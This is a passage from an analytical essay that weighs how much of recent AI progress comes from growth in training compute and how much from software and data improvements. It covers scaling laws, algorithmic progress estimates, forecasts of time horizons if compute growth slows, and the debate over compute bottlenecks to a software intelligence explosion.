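Sutton attributed this pattern ultimately to Moore's law, or more generally to the falling cost of computation. For recent language models, that falling cost is only part of the reason, because most of the growth in their training compute came from higher spending.

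A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still supplying knowledge, but in other places. Convolutional networks recognize images well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need many times more computation. People also design the network for each problem and label the training examples. Brooks thought networks still lacked useful built-in knowledge, such as how an object's real color relates to the color a camera records. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

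Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing, that the computers in a self-driving car used 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He was right that universities would fall behind, but he underestimated how much companies would pay. The largest known training run when he wrote was AlphaGo Zero's, and the largest now uses nearly 6,000 times as much compute.

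Brooks's point about human ingenuity is compatible with Sutton's view, since Sutton accepted convolution as one of the few ideas worth building into AI systems. Sutton advised looking for methods that keep improving with more compute, and people have to invent those too. His essay therefore can't establish how much of the progress came from compute and how much from inventions.

### What ten times the compute buys

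For language models, researchers can measure the effect of compute directly. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, so better predictions mean a lower loss. When developers train larger models on more text, the loss L falls with training compute C according to a scaling law:

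L = L₀ + a × C^(−α).

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks by the same percentage each time compute grows tenfold. In Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the exponent α is 0.093. Take a model with a loss of 2.9, of which 1.0 is reducible. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81:

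| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity (e to the power of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.90 | 18.2 |
| 10× | 2.71 | 15.0 |
| 100× | 2.55 | 12.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.43 | 11.3 |

A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Small differences in the exponent greatly change how much compute is needed to reduce the loss. With an exponent of 0.093, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.154 that DeepMind researchers found in 2022, using different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens, it takes 90 times the compute.

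Developers also have to decide how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into the network. The 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so under that rule ten times as much compute would allow about 3.2 times as many of each.

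A lower loss doesn't translate directly into more useful answers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning in post-training, so scaling laws for loss miss much of the recent progress.

### Software progress and effective compute

Effective compute is training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Software progress is the growth of A, or equivalently the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the same performance.

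In an early measurement from image recognition, OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020) reported that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period. Cotra later used the 44-fold figure in her forecast.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected the published results of 230 models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the year. It measures software progress as the effect of the year when size and text are held constant. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

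Later studies measured models' abilities instead of their loss. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts many tests on one scale and finds that reaching the same score takes about six times less compute each year, though another way of fitting the data gives 20 times. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Aaron Scher measured how quickly compute requirements fell for various levels of ability.

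Anson Ho, who led the study of 230 models, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was that software improves 10-fold a year once post-training is included, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The last column of the table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, its average since 2020, and shows how much of the growth in effective compute would then come from compute itself.

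| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, from loss | 3× | 1.5–64× | 59% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from task length | 3.5× | 2–37× | 56% |
| Epoch AI, from many tests | 6× | 2–50× | 47% |
| Scher, median across levels of ability | 16× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× | 37% |
| Ho's 2026 best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 41% |

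Compute's share of AI's progress runs from 70% at one end of Ho's range to 29% at the other. If training compute now grows only threefold a year, as OpenAI's has since GPT-4, his best guess implies a share of 32%.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Such a study needs models with known training compute and scores on a test that stays useful for years. Few models have both, and an estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, software would become 244 million times more efficient in a year.

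Ho and colleagues also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, but Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, pointed out that some have better software than others. If laboratories with more compute have better methods, the formula counts some of the methods' effect as an effect of compute. Leaving the year out of a formula for chess ratings causes the same kind of error. According to Epoch AI, correcting the error could raise or lower the estimate, and true progress might be as much as nine times slower. The studies also miss most of the gains from post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Scores can rise, too, because developers train for the tests.

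It is still likely that software progress makes training compute several times more effective each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies gains of two to five times a year.

The cause of these gains is less clear. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues, in a post shared as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain, because most of it is better training data. Developers now filter web text heavily and spend billions of dollars on data. They can also train a small model on a larger one's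 output, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest method to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but combining the newest text and method improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two gains partly overlap.

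The result supports Millidge, and also Brooks's point that people put much of their ingenuity into training data, but it may not hold for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. Patel and Han think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

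### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a different reason why measured progress is so fast. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In the first version of their paper, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29. In both versions, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about two and a half.

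This happens when the new design has a larger exponent in its scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) for the old design and as C^(−β) for the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs more compute by a factor proportional to

C^(β/α − 1).

If the exponents α and β were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. The measured figures imply that β is about 1.4 times α, so the advantage grows roughly as C^0.4. Developers who train a larger transformer therefore get a larger efficiency gain without inventing anything.

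Gundlach and colleagues also removed newer features from a modern transformer, including better ways of encoding word order and of keeping the numbers inside the network in range. Most features gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM multiply to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 because the changes overlap.

Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. The transformer, as developers first scaled it, contributed 352-fold, and Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and training text added another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, but they used a single factor of seven for its advantage over the earlier design. They noted that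 this would be too low if the transformer had helped developers make use of more compute.

Progress was much slower for a small developer. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law. The estimate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, seem to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM as their training compute grows, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that measure their software progress is zero.

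Effective compute is meant to separate algorithmic efficiency (A) from physical compute (C), but here A depends on C. If an invention saves little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, the saving comes from both the invention and the size of the run, much as faster computers and better chess programs depended on each other. The shares in the table above therefore probably understate compute's contribution, because they count all such savings as software progress.

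The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the result relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times more. A small error in either scaling exponent would greatly change the total. The researchers also found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Larger training runs don't explain all of AI's progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time reasoning models arrived, and most leading models in the faster period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Better data and new kinds of post-training are more likely causes, though developers were also using more compute for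 experiments and for each answer.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect the "time horizon" of AI agents. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses this term for the length of software task that an agent can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

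Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and software A improves through experiments that use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves (it is unrelated to the β above), and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of software settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If software grew faster than that, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rates of software and the time horizon.

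The model also depends on the time horizon rising as a fixed power of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share methods. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some flattening at the top.

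For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which continue the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require would come after the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still slow progress by about 45%.

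The effect would be larger if spending stopped growing entirely. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so if compute grew only as fast as chip price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, time horizons would double about every 21 months instead of every 7.

The baseline dates already look too late. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from an earlier estimate of 165. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, though this estimate rests on few long tasks, and the times assigned to them are partly guesses. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or 16 months at 131 days each. The 50% milestone would then come around the middle of 2027, before the assumed slowdown begins. If the growth rate halved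 immediately, it would come in late 2028.

Progress sped up while the largest training runs hardly grew, but this is a weak objection to the model. The model's input is all the compute a company uses for research and training, and OpenAI kept spending more on that. A stronger objection is that the model treats experimental compute as the only input to software progress, and so assumes that AI researchers could not speed up that progress.

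### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Once AI can do all AI research, better software provides more and smarter AI researchers, which then improve the software further. Progress accelerates if this feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

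The usual reply is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula from economics. Let K be compute, L the amount of research labor and Y the speed of software progress, all equal to 1 today:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how well labor can replace compute. If it is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are:

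| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI had used a value of −0.4, from a study of labor and machinery in US manufacturing. Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, while automated research might multiply labor many thousands of times. Those studies also account for additional workers but not for smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

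Skeptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs can reliably test new ideas, since many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Better algorithms don't increase the number of such experiments. Davidson points out that for a decade the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near their size have been possible, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

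That is good evidence only if the progress came from new ideas. If much of it came from scaling up the transformer, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then growth in training compute produced that progress, which would stop if compute stopped growing. Better data may be a way around this. Improving a collection of text mostly means trying filters and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do quickly. However, the best-supported part of that evidence comes from small models, and filtering the same web pages repeatedly can't keep helping forever.

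Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well labor replaces compute, and got contradictory answers. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Labor can replace compute well enough for progress to keep accelerating if σ is above 1, but below that, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier.

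The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers (σ) was 2.58 when compute was measured in FLOP. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, when compute was measured by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages.

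Neither result is reliable. There are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that experiments used several times as much compute as final training runs. If the ratio of research to training compute changed over the decade, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

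Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists others: human labor for tasks AI can't do, data, and the compute to train new models and run the automated researchers. A new algorithm improves only the models that developers train or adapt with it, so a company with fixed compute can't immediately turn every discovery into a better model.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho is more convinced that compute is a bottleneck, but he puts the chance of software progress that large at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range. He suggests that testing individual innovations in much larger models and observing how quickly software improves when researchers are short of compute could narrow the disagreement.
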